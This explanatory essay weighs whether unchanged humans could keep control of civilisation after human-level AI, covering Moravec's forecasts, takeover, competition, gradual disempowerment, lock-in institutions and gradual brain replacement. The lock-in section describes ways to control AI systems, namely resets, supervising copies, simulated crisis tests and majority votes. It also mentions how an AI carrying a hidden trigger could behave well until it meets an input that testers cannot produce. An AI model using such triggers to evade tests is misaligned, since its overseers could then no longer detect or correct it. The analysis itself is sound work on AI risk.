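# Whether humans can stay in control after human-level AI, and whether to replace the brain part by part in response

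## What is being claimed, and over what timescale

Writers on artificial intelligence have disagreed since at least the 1980s about what would happen to humans once machines think as well as people do. One argument is that a civilisation run by unchanged biological humans would last no more than a few centuries after machines match and then outpace human thought, but that people could still survive by gradually replacing their biological parts, including the brain, with synthetic ones.

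In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) gave an early version of both steps. Biological evolution took billions of years to produce brains that can learn, and culture has developed much faster since. Moravec expected culture to stop depending on biological evolution once machine minds match human ones, because those minds could then design smarter successors, which could do the same. He wanted to take part in this, and wrote that people would want to become "full, unfettered players". He doubted that genetic engineering would be enough, since a redesigned human would still think with neurons, which switch fewer than a thousand times a second.

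Moravec estimated that the retina does the work of a billion computer instructions a second, and multiplied by 10,000 to get 10 trillion for the whole brain. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. If that trend continued, a supercomputer would match the brain around 2010 and a personal computer around 2030.

### The argument in seven premises

The first step rests on two premises:

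1. Machines will reach human level, and superintelligence will follow.
2. Once that has happened, unchanged biological humans cannot keep control of civilisation for more than a few centuries.

If both are true, a civilisation run by unchanged humans ends within that time, either because the humans are gone or because they no longer run it. The second step needs five more:

3. It matters that people now living, or their descendants, go on taking part in civilisation, and changing their bodies and brains is a price worth paying for that.
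4. Consciousness survives when synthetic parts take over the work of neurons.
5. The person at the end of the process is the same person who began it.
6. Engineers can develop the procedure, and people can go through it, before human control is gone.
7. People with synthetic brains would keep a place among machines that never had a human brain to start from.

The two steps are separable. Someone can accept that human control is unstable but think replacement is a form of suicide, or want replacement for reasons unrelated to control. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in *Scientific American* about longer lives and better minds. He thought people would replace worn body parts, then augment their brains, and eventually use nanotechnology to replace their brains entirely.

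The second step also requires premises 4 to 7 to all be true. A reader who gives each of them a 70% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the four combined only a 24% chance. They are probably not independent, since a view of what minds are tends to settle both 4 and 5, so the true figure could well be higher. Even so, the second step is a more demanding claim than it appears from any one premise.

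Three technologies come up repeatedly, but the argument concerns only the first, gradual substitution. This means replacing a living person's biological parts, including brain tissue, in small steps until few or none remain. Moravec's essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* briefly describes a version in which electronics that already link a brain to the outside world replace its grey matter bit by bit as the tissue fails. Scan-and-copy means recording a brain's structure and running a model of it elsewhere, without replacing the living brain step by step. A model detailed enough to reproduce the brain's behaviour is a whole-brain emulation. "Uploading" covers both gradual substitution and scan-and-copy. The third technology, a brain-computer interface, is a device that records from the brain or stimulates it. It adds to the brain without replacing any of it, so it is at most a preliminary to gradual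 substitution.

### How close human-level AI is

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do all, or almost all, tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Cost matters for premise 2 because a machine that can do an engineer's job at a hundred times the engineer's salary would displace hardly anyone.

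Human-level AI had not arrived by December 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a test, dated 17 November, of six leading models on real tasks from the research group's office. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index.

However, machines do much of the research that produces their successors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now publishes figures on this, its oversight of AI agents and its use of computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Reuters gave the main numbers in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, on the news site KSL. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March. It worked alongside people on more than 90% of the work and ran no part of it fully autonomously.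 These figures are relevant to the second half of premise 1, because the more of the research AI can do, the shorter the likely gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive differ by decades. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a 10 November post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives some of the earliest dates. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave much later ones.

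| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would sooner keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human ones and no AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% chance before 2100; if so, even odds by 2050, with the middle half of the probability between 2039 and 2065 |
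| Forecasting Research Institute, median superforecaster | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, even odds by 2047 |

The panel was forecasting the year in which most of its members would agree that such a system exists, and that agreement could come later than the system itself. Multiplying the panel's two expert figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

The two sets of forecasters also had different evidence. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts because of a later estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's own models had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%. The panel's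 answers to one short-range question also suggest that its members underestimated the pace of progress. They had to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

That favours the earlier dates, though a forecast that moved this far in response to one report could move back. The difference between the dates matters a great deal for premise 6 but hardly at all for premise 2, which is about the next few centuries and changes little whether they start in 2027 or 2065.

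### Two senses of human control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the loss of control rarely define what people stand to lose. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Control has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and later reset them. The system must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It needs enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and its parts must pursue goals that fit those of the whole. Their example of such a loop at the largest scale is humanity's response to the thinning of the ozone layer, in which it detected the problem, decided to ban the chemicals responsible, and carried out the ban.

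Humanity has no central authority or written objectives. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating one another. Chin and colleagues therefore describe control at this scale as the collective ability to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future. People can have this kind of control without directly commanding every AI system.

The word "reset" distinguishes two senses of human control. In the strict sense, living humans make civilisation's main decisions and can revise them. In the loose sense, institutions, possibly run by AI, faithfully pursue goals that humans once set.

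A civilisation could have control in the loose sense without having it in the strict sense. Suppose that in 2060 a world assembly adopts a charter with three goals: no one goes hungry, no state attacks another, and half of the land stays wild. The assembly gives the charter to AI-run institutions and dissolves itself. Two hundred years later, all three goals are met. Nearly everyone then alive votes to build towns on some of the wild land. The institutions refuse, correctly, because the charter has no procedure for amending it. No machine has malfunctioned or rebelled. Humans still have perfect control in the loose sense, but they lost control in the strict sense when the assembly dissolved itself in 2060.

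Premise 2 concerns the strict sense, so some of the disagreement over it is only apparent. Someone who expects human goals to last for millennia may be thinking of the charter, while someone who expects humans to lose control may be thinking of the voters.

Strict control is also a matter of degree, and nobody has ever had all of it. The essay *the choice transition* gives the example of people in the 1870s, who probably did not hope that their great-great-grandchildren would have nuclear weapons, social media and climate change. Premise 2 predicts that humans will lose the partial control they have now.

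### Extinction, survival without influence, survival in a changed form

Civilisation could stop being run by unchanged humans in several ways, some far worse than others. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. They insist that a claim of extinction needs its own argument, because people live in many places and circumstances, and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster.

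They distinguish this from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. People might remain alive and prosperous throughout. The Futurist (1999), reviewing Moravec's later book *Robot*, described such a future, in which humans enjoy a long and idyllic retirement on robot-provided wealth but are reduced to the status of pets or animals in a nature preserve.

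The second step is supposed to let people survive in a changed form, with synthetic bodies and brains and perhaps still a say in what happens. But if every living person went through gradual substitution and no one had biological children afterwards, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct in the biological sense that Sienicki and Sienicki use, even if no one had died. Whether that would be a catastrophe or a success depends on premises 4 and 5. The outcomes can also overlap, since people with synthetic brains might survive but have no more influence than the pets.

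Premise 2 requires only survival without influence. Good reasons to think that AI will not kill everyone therefore leave it standing.

### Why centuries

The first step is a claim about whether human control is stable. Here, an arrangement is unstable if it is likely to end within a few centuries even though nobody sets out to end it. Small risks add up over that time. If human control has a 0.5% chance of ending in any given year, it has about a 95% chance of lasting a decade, and most people living under it would reasonably call it secure. But its chance of lasting three hundred years is only about 22% (0.995 to the power of 300).

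That calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. If the risk instead began at 0.5% and shrank by a fiftieth each year, control would have about a 78% chance of lasting indefinitely. The risk might shrink like that after a lock-in, an event that largely settles some important feature of the long-term future. It might also grow, as machines further surpass the people meant to direct them. Much of the disagreement over premise 2 is about how the yearly risk would change over time.

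A sudden AI takeover is a different danger, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people fail to stop them in time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks a takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause. The slower process can happen without any hostile act. Sienicki and Sienicki describe it as a sequence in which people transfer consequential authority to AI, their own agency erodes, and they lose any realistic way to take the authority back. People who have delegated authority but can still revise the arrangement have not lost control. Other writers call the erosion of agency gradual disempowerment.

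Competition could drive the process even if no one wanted it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. It gives as a precedent the rise of agriculture, which happened without anyone deciding that humanity should take up farming. Competition could have this effect even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so solving the takeover problem would not by itself refute premise 2.

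The first step would be true even if a takeover happened next year, since human control would still end within a few centuries. But no one could develop and carry out the replacement of human brains in a year, so the second step helps only if humans stay in control long enough after human-level AI arrives to finish the replacement.

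## The case that unchanged humans would lose control

The case for premise 2 consists of three independent arguments, about the speed of machine thought, competition among those who use it, and what happens to institutions that no longer need human work.

### Speed

In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec explained that humans have two forms of heredity, DNA and the culture they pass on through example, language, books and, lately, machines. The culture already contains far more information than the DNA, but it has always needed human brains to hold it and human hands to act on it. Moravec expected that to change from about 2050, with robots that could replace people "in every essential task", including running companies and doing research.

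He saw this as the end of a long trend. The human mind evolved to hold the skills and memories of stone-age life. As people learned more, they coped by moving more and more of it out of their heads. They divided up the work, made up poems as memory aids, built schools, wrote things down, and finally made machines that do some of the thinking without them. On this view, a culture that runs entirely on machines would be one more step in that trend.

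The difference in speed is one reason to think humans could not keep up after that step. The parts of a 1989 computer already switched billions of times a second, more than a million times faster than a neuron, which switches fewer than a thousand times a second. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec also estimated that computers' capacity to handle information had been growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did during evolution.

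A machine whose parts are a million times faster than neurons would not necessarily think a million times faster than a person, because a brain has a vast number of neurons working at once and a computer with fewer parts needs faster ones just to match it. Thinking a thousand times faster than a person would take a thousand times the brain's computing power. If costs kept falling at the rate Moravec expected, a machine that powerful would cost no more than a human-speed machine had cost twenty years before.

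Moravec used the thousandfold figure in *After Life* for a person whose mind a robot surgeon has moved into a computer, but it applies equally to a machine that was never human. At that speed, a machine would do about six weeks of thinking in an hour, eleven months while a minister slept for eight hours, and 4,000 years during a four-year term of office. In a century it would do 100,000 years of thinking, which is as long as Moravec reckoned our ancestors had lived as hunter-gatherers. Two years later he raised the speed-up to ten thousand, at which an old friend's sentence would seem to take hours.

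People also take in and act on information slowly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister surveyed how quickly people use information when they type, move, perceive and remember. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this measure counts only differences that change the outcome, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard. The rate is usually around 10 bits a second. Someone who made decisions nonstop at that rate for a working year of 2,000 hours would produce about nine megabytes of information.

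*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives a higher figure for speech, about 39 bits a second across 17 languages, and describes an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They think the limit of 10 bits a second holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which carries far more information. The objection is fair, but it does little to show that humans could keep control, because supervising a machine is deliberate thought.

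Speed alone does not remove anyone from power. Shareholders who meet once a year can dismiss managers who work every day, and a slow human could likewise direct a fast machine by setting its goals, forbidding some actions and keeping the power to switch it off. The physical world also limits what fast thinkers can do, since wheat takes a season to grow however fast anyone thinks. But speed makes it harder to maintain the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that Chin and colleagues require for control. If a machine can do months of work overnight, its supervisors have to sample the work or get other machines to check it. They may still be in control, but they depend on the checkers.

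Moravec's past forecasts give some idea of how far to trust his timelines. He reviewed them in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the early 1970s he thought that matching the brain would take a trillion operations a second, and that an Apollo-scale effort could build such a computer in about ten years, but no one made that effort. He raised the estimate to 10 trillion in the 1980s, and to 100 trillion in the 1990s, when he began to scale up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. The table compares his main dated forecasts with what happened. Its graphics-card prices are launch prices, and his "instructions" are only roughly comparable to a modern card's arithmetic operations.

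| Moravec's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A supercomputer reaches 10 trillion instructions a second by about 2010 (made in 1989) | Held, and early: several machines had passed that speed by the early 2000s |
| A personal computer reaches the same speed by about 2030 (made in 1989) | Held, and early: a $249 graphics card from July 2025 does 13 trillion |
| A $1,000 computer reaches 100 trillion by about 2030 (made in the 1990s) | On course: in January 2025 a $999 card did 56 trillion and a $1,999 card did 105 trillion |
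| General-purpose robots cook meals, clean bathrooms and tune cars, starting between 2000 and 2010 (made in 1991) | Failed: no such robot was on sale by 2010 |
| "Superb intellectual capabilities" are for sale by 2030 (made in 1989) | Held, and early: the AI that leads a quarter of Anthropic's research and development is a commercial product |

The hardware half of this argument has independent support. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, found that hardware prices were close to the trend line Moravec had drawn in 1997.

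His predictions about robots were much less accurate. In 1991 he expected a billion operations a second to be enough for a household robot with the brainpower of a reptile. By 2004 computers of that speed were running vehicles that could navigate on their own, but he compared their brainpower to a guppy's. He also wrongly expected robotics to make the fastest progress on the hardest problems, and compared the neural networks of the 1980s to slugs. Neural networks later produced the reasoning systems now on sale, well before anyone had built a robot body good enough to go with them.

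The mixed record matters less for premise 2 than it might seem, because at Moravec's rate of progress, even a hundredfold error about the brain's computing power moves the predicted date by only thirteen years. The failure with robots is more relevant, because machines cannot do "every essential task" while they still need people to build factories and mend pipes, and that gives people some leverage. But this dependence would have to last for centuries to keep humans in control.

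Moravec's argument leaves a gap, though. He wrote that society *could* run without people. It does not follow that people would let it.

### Competition

Assadi's precedent for an evolutionary future is the replacement of foraging by farming. He says farming probably spread because it produced more food than foraging on the same land, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations brought farmers and foragers into conflict over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died, or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. Yet the early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the foragers, and the writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because no one chose it.

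AI could spread in the same way, by making its users stronger rather than by making anyone's life better. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion piece from November 2023, describes two hypothetical states run by AI, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to its people's pleasures. Its rival grows stronger by spending less on people and more on resources and technology. It might eventually take over the first state and then dispense with its own people too.

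Competition can also change what the competitors want. Assadi imagines a world where digital minds are the main inhabitants and decision-makers. They are easy to copy and modify, so they quickly evolve traits that make them better at their jobs, perhaps a greater ability to focus or a greater fear of underperforming. They lose traits that don't help, as whales lost their feet. If someone later manages to stop the competition and choose a direction, the minds making that choice will already have different values from the people who started the competition.

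One objection is that many uncompetitive practices survive today. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. Constitutions and religions have also shaped societies for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Assadi suspects that the modern period is unusual. People are far richer than they need to be to survive, so they can tolerate some inefficiency, but that would change if economic growth stopped and the population caught up. Technology has also changed so quickly that the most competitive practices at each stage have not had time to drive out the rest.

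Neither of these reasons shows how soon the change would happen. Premise 2 requires it within a few centuries, whereas farming took thousands of years to win out. The speed argument helps explain why this change could be faster. Farmers could not multiply faster than human families grow, but a company can copy a digital worker as fast as it can buy computers, so selection among such workers could go through many rounds in the time it takes a parliament to pass a law.

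The Scientific American piece also observes, more hopefully, that new forms of life do not always eliminate old ones. Bacteria persisted after plants and animals evolved, and some now live in animals' guts. Machines do not need oxygen or organic food, so they might leave for the outer planets and let humans keep the Earth. Humans would then survive, but they might have no more control over civilisation than bacteria do.

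Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future.

**A world government** could ban practices that bring military or economic advantage but almost nobody wants. States might form one by agreement, or a single state might conquer the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. But no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government would also have to last, since competition would start again if it broke up.

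**Strong multilateral coordination** means that separate actors agree to hold back and keep to the agreement. The fishers of Alanya in Turkey managed it in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day, and policed the system themselves. States have a harder time, because they often cannot prove how strong they are without giving away secrets, and because no one can hold them to their promises. Technology might help with both problems, for instance if rival states jointly built robots to enforce a treaty. But technology might also make cheating easier. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest wrote innocent-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads, and the winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

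**A strong defensive advantage** would let a community ignore its competitors because they could not harm it. Foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Assadi notes that the expansion of the universe will eventually put groups of galaxies out of each other's reach, but that will take tens of billions of years, so it cannot protect anyone in the next three hundred years.

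These conditions yield a lower bound. Assume that an evolutionary future is unavoidable if all three are missing. Then its probability cannot be lower than the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi does not argue for particular numbers. If a reader gives the three terms 60%, 70% and 80%, the bound is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%. A more optimistic reader who gives each term 30% gets a bound of just under 3%. The bound falls below 1% only if a reader is more than 99% sure that at least one of the conditions will hold. More modest beliefs can combine to produce that confidence. For example, a reader could think that a world government is 79% likely, that strong coordination is 79% likely if there is none, and that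 a strong defensive advantage is 79% likely if both fail.

Assadi also corrects for the chance that humanity dies out, or that uncontrolled AI seizes power, before competition has had its full effect. If that chance is 20%, the 34% falls to 27%. For premise 2, the correction raises the probability instead, because extinction and takeover also end human control. Adding the 20% to the 27% gives a 47% chance of losing control.

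The assumption behind the bound may be wrong, because even with all three conditions missing, rapid technological change might keep disrupting the competition long enough that no single way of life wins. If the chance of that is one in four, the bound falls from 34% to 25%. The bound also has no time limit, so the share of it that falls within three centuries is smaller still, by an unknown amount.

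But avoiding an evolutionary future would not be enough to keep humans in control. Assadi would count the future as chosen if a group of people once chose the goals of the AI systems that then govern, even if no one could revise them afterwards. That is human control only in the loose sense, as with the charter of 2060. A world government could also be a dictatorship, or consist of machines. So the probability of losing control in the strict sense could be well above the bound.

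### Lost dependence

In the competition argument, the danger to a society comes from its rivals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a society's own institutions could stop serving the people in them.

People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking, or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because an economy or a state that needs people's work has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence may be the more important of the two, and that it is easy to miss because no one has ever seen a society without it. AI would weaken this influence by doing the work instead of people.

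Kulveit and colleagues base their account of the economy on two American figures: consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and people mostly have money because companies need their work. Once AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply, a company that keeps human staff, or waits for a human to approve each decision, becomes less competitive than one that does neither. People stop training for jobs that they expect machines to take, so the replacement happens sooner. In the authors' simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

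People might still live comfortably after that, on income from shares or payments from the state. But they would control a shrinking part of the economy, and companies would increasingly serve other customers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford even necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

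Culture also depends on people, because customs and beliefs spread from mind to mind. Some are bad for the people who hold them, but in the past a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. If AI systems can create, pass on and respond to ideas, an idea can spread without any human believers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make Llama 3.1 405B, a different company's model, behave like Sydney. The harm was slight, but the pattern had spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

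States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to obey. A government that was funded by the profits of AI and used AI for policing would be free of these constraints. It might also be able to predict protests and shut them down before they had any effect. Elections could continue, but the government could ignore the results at less risk to itself.

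The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Their people tend to be less involved in politics, and their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. This supports the claim that governments listen less to people they do not need. It doesn't show how much influence people could lose, because even an oil state needs human soldiers and clerks. An AI-run state might need neither, and no such state has existed, so the outcome could be worse than in rentier states but is also harder to predict.

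The three systems may not keep each other in check. Suppose wages collapse and voters get the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it shifts the burden onto the state. People who used to fund the government now depend on it, so the government gains power over them just as it stops needing them. Asking the state to protect culture from AI has a similar drawback, because officials then decide what citizens may read and hear, including about the officials themselves. Giving voters more power over the state doesn't avoid the problem either, because AI-made culture may be shaping what voters want.

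Each loss also makes the others more likely. A company that gains from replacing workers can spend some of the gain on lobbying, advertising or buying media outlets. The tobacco industry used its money to influence both policy and public attitudes for decades. Looser rules and a friendlier public then let the company replace more workers. Workers who have lost their wages have less money to campaign with and cannot threaten to strike. A country that stays out of this process may end up weaker than its neighbours, which brings back Assadi's problem.

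In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that accounts like this one leave out most of what societies do when technology disrupts them. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes things worse and treat people as onlookers, although history suggests that people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did so in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. The next people to lose their jobs will often be highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

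Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both the economy and public debate, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. He therefore expects several paths, some of which could reverse. Expecting superintelligence might even prevent it, if enough people act on the warning in time. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in the social order caused by anticipating the technology rather than by the technology itself.

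Some of this criticism is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, redistribution and revolt, and give reasons to think each would be weaker than it looks. But Jedlička is right that they leave important parts of the mechanism unspecified. They show which way the incentives point, but not how far labour's share of income has to fall before governments stop listening to voters, how long any of the steps would take, or how strong the resistance would be.

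Sahoo (2026) tries to supply the missing dates with a simulation in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. In it, institutions chase visible crises and neglect slow ones until people have lost the ability to govern. The point of no return comes after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards. These numbers come from the equations Sahoo chose, not from data, so they add little to the case. The model also consists of reinforcing loops, which Jedlička objects to.

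His critique weakens the idea of a smooth, worldwide slide more than it weakens premise 2. He accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment much like what Kulveit and colleagues describe. He also accepts that a failed revolt can entrench the order it tried to overthrow, and the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Resistance also has to work for a very long time, because a strike or an election can delay the replacement of human workers by a decade without removing the incentive to replace them.

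Much therefore depends on when people resist. Strikes, taxpayer revolts and mutinies work because someone needs the workers, taxpayers or soldiers involved. Jedlička's objection could defeat the argument if people use that leverage early, to set up institutions that still answer to them after their work has lost its value. By the time the damage is obvious, they may have little leverage left.

### An illustration: small risks over centuries

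None of the three arguments gives a yearly probability of losing control, so the following figures only illustrate what different probabilities would imply.

If humans have a 1% chance of losing control each year, their chance of still being in control is about 37% after 100 years (0.99 to the power of 100) and about 5% after 300 years. The table gives the same calculation for smaller risks.

| Yearly chance of losing control | Worlds still in control after 100 years | After 300 years |
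|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.23% | 79% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.035% | 97% | 90% |

A 90% chance of keeping control for 300 years therefore requires a yearly risk of about 0.035%, or one in 2,850. Premise 2 holds over the same period if the risk averages more than about 0.23% a year, well below the 1% in the first row.

The yearly risk could start well above the average. Suppose it is 2% for the first thirty years after human-level AI, while companies and governments are deciding how much to hand over. Humans would then have about a 55% chance of staying in control through those years. The risk would have to drop to about 0.03% a year and stay there for the remaining 270 years for humans to be more likely than not to keep control for the full three centuries.

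## The case that human control could last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that people could use human-level AI, without superintelligence, to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. By comparison, an institution with a yearly failure risk of 0.03% would last more than 3,000 years on average, which is already longer than any government has lasted.

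Past governments fell or changed course for reasons that human-level AI might remove. Some lost wars, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after 12 years. Others changed course when a leader died, or when a new technology helped new values spread, as the printing press did for Protestantism. In many coups, soldiers who were supposed to protect the state attacked it or stood aside. A world government would have no foreign enemies, software doesn't age, and AI soldiers that shared the government's goals would have no reason to join a coup.

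Some of these changes might matter less than others. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues also cite, suggests that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer if people did not age.

### Keeping a goal unchanged

An institution meant to last needs a record of its goal that people can still interpret much later. A written constitution doesn't preserve everything its founders meant. No one can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing minds as well as texts, such as whole-brain emulations of the founders or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with them. Centuries later, officials could start up a stored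 mind, describe a new situation and ask for a ruling.

Computers can preserve such a record almost perfectly. A computer can keep several copies of the same data and repair any copy that differs from the majority. As long as errors are random and independent, the chance that they corrupt most of the copies falls exponentially with the number of copies. The method also works for calculations if several machines carry out each step and the most common answer becomes the input to the next. A calculation of *w* steps then takes a number of operations proportional to *w* × log *w*, which is practical even when *w* is huge. A meteor could still destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep others around the world.

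All this protects the stored goal, but not the AI systems that act on it. These systems have to learn about the world, and learning might change what they want even if every computation runs correctly. Human values seem to be a mixture of many intuitions and habits of thought, with no separate part of the brain that holds the goal, and AI systems may be similar. Finnveden and colleagues cannot rule out such drift, so they describe ways for an institution to contain it.

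One way to keep control of AI systems is to reset them often. An institution could return an AI that does routine work to a thoroughly tested state every evening. It could not do this with an AI that does research, which would need to remember months of work. Instead, copies of that AI that had learned much less could supervise it, and would have to approve each new design. For the most important decisions, the institution could start up many fresh copies of the original AI and give them the evidence in different orders. Verdicts that depended on the order would be a sign of drift.

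The institution would also test its systems in simulated crises. Testers at least as capable as the AI could find and remove any clue that the crisis was simulated. But some inputs are easy to recognise and nearly impossible to produce. For example, an AI might behave well until it sees the prime factors of some enormous number, which no tester can calculate. Finnveden and colleagues propose closer supervision whenever such an input appears, along with tools for reading an AI's internal computations. They are less sure of this part than of the part about storage.

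### Majority votes

The institution could use majority votes to deal with random drift. Suppose that 11 AI systems vote on whether a plan is safe, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that six or more of them are wrong at once is

Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(11 − k) ≈ 0.0003

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k systems are wrong. That is about 0.03%. With 21 systems, the chance falls to about one in 740,000.

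However, copies of the same AI have the same training and probably the same blind spots. The table shows what happens if all 11 systems make some of their errors together, while each is still wrong 10% of the time.

| Share of each system's errors that all 11 make together | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| A tenth | 1.0% |
| Half | 5.0% |
| All | 10% |

If all the systems share just a tenth of their errors, the majority is wrong about 34 times as often as it would be with independent errors. Adding more systems to the vote barely helps, since even a million would still all be wrong on the same 1% of decisions.

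Redundancy removes only uncorrelated errors, which is one reason Finnveden and colleagues want to give the copies different information. But some arguments might mislead every copy however they were presented. The institution could then train a weaker AI to recognise those arguments and keep them away from the copies. It could also halt philosophy, or all technological progress, so that its systems never met a situation their founders hadn't considered. That would be a grim way to keep control, but a stagnant civilisation of this kind might well last for millions of years on Earth.

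### Holding off rivals

Finnveden and colleagues then imagine that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It would in effect be a world government, which is one of the three conditions that Assadi thinks could prevent an evolutionary future. Natural disasters would be unlikely to destroy it. The worst ones threaten civilisation mainly by blocking the sun with dust for a few years, and machines with another source of energy could keep running through that.

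Since the institution would not need people's work, they could threaten it only by actively attacking it. It could also afford to have AI guards watch them. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has, or about $88,000 a year for an AI guard running around the clock. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, the guard would cost about $400 a year after thirty years.

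Finnveden and colleagues don't think so much surveillance would be necessary. It would probably be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power, or leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space. The institution might also have to ban AI better than its own. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack could do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in a world with many.

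### What has to be true first

The argument requires a solution to the alignment problem, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a fairly easy version would be enough. The systems would only have to be as capable as humans, and they could be slow and expensive to check, because a dominant institution could forbid faster competitors. But people would have to solve the problem before misaligned systems were widely used. Otherwise, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to eventually rule the world, which would make premise 2 true for a different reason.

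A large majority of the world's economic and military powers would also have to agree to set up the institution. *AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about whether people could build such an institution, and says little about whether they will. One workable design would refute premise 2 if the premise means that humans *cannot* keep control. If the premise is instead a forecast that they will not, the design counts against it only if people are likely to use it.

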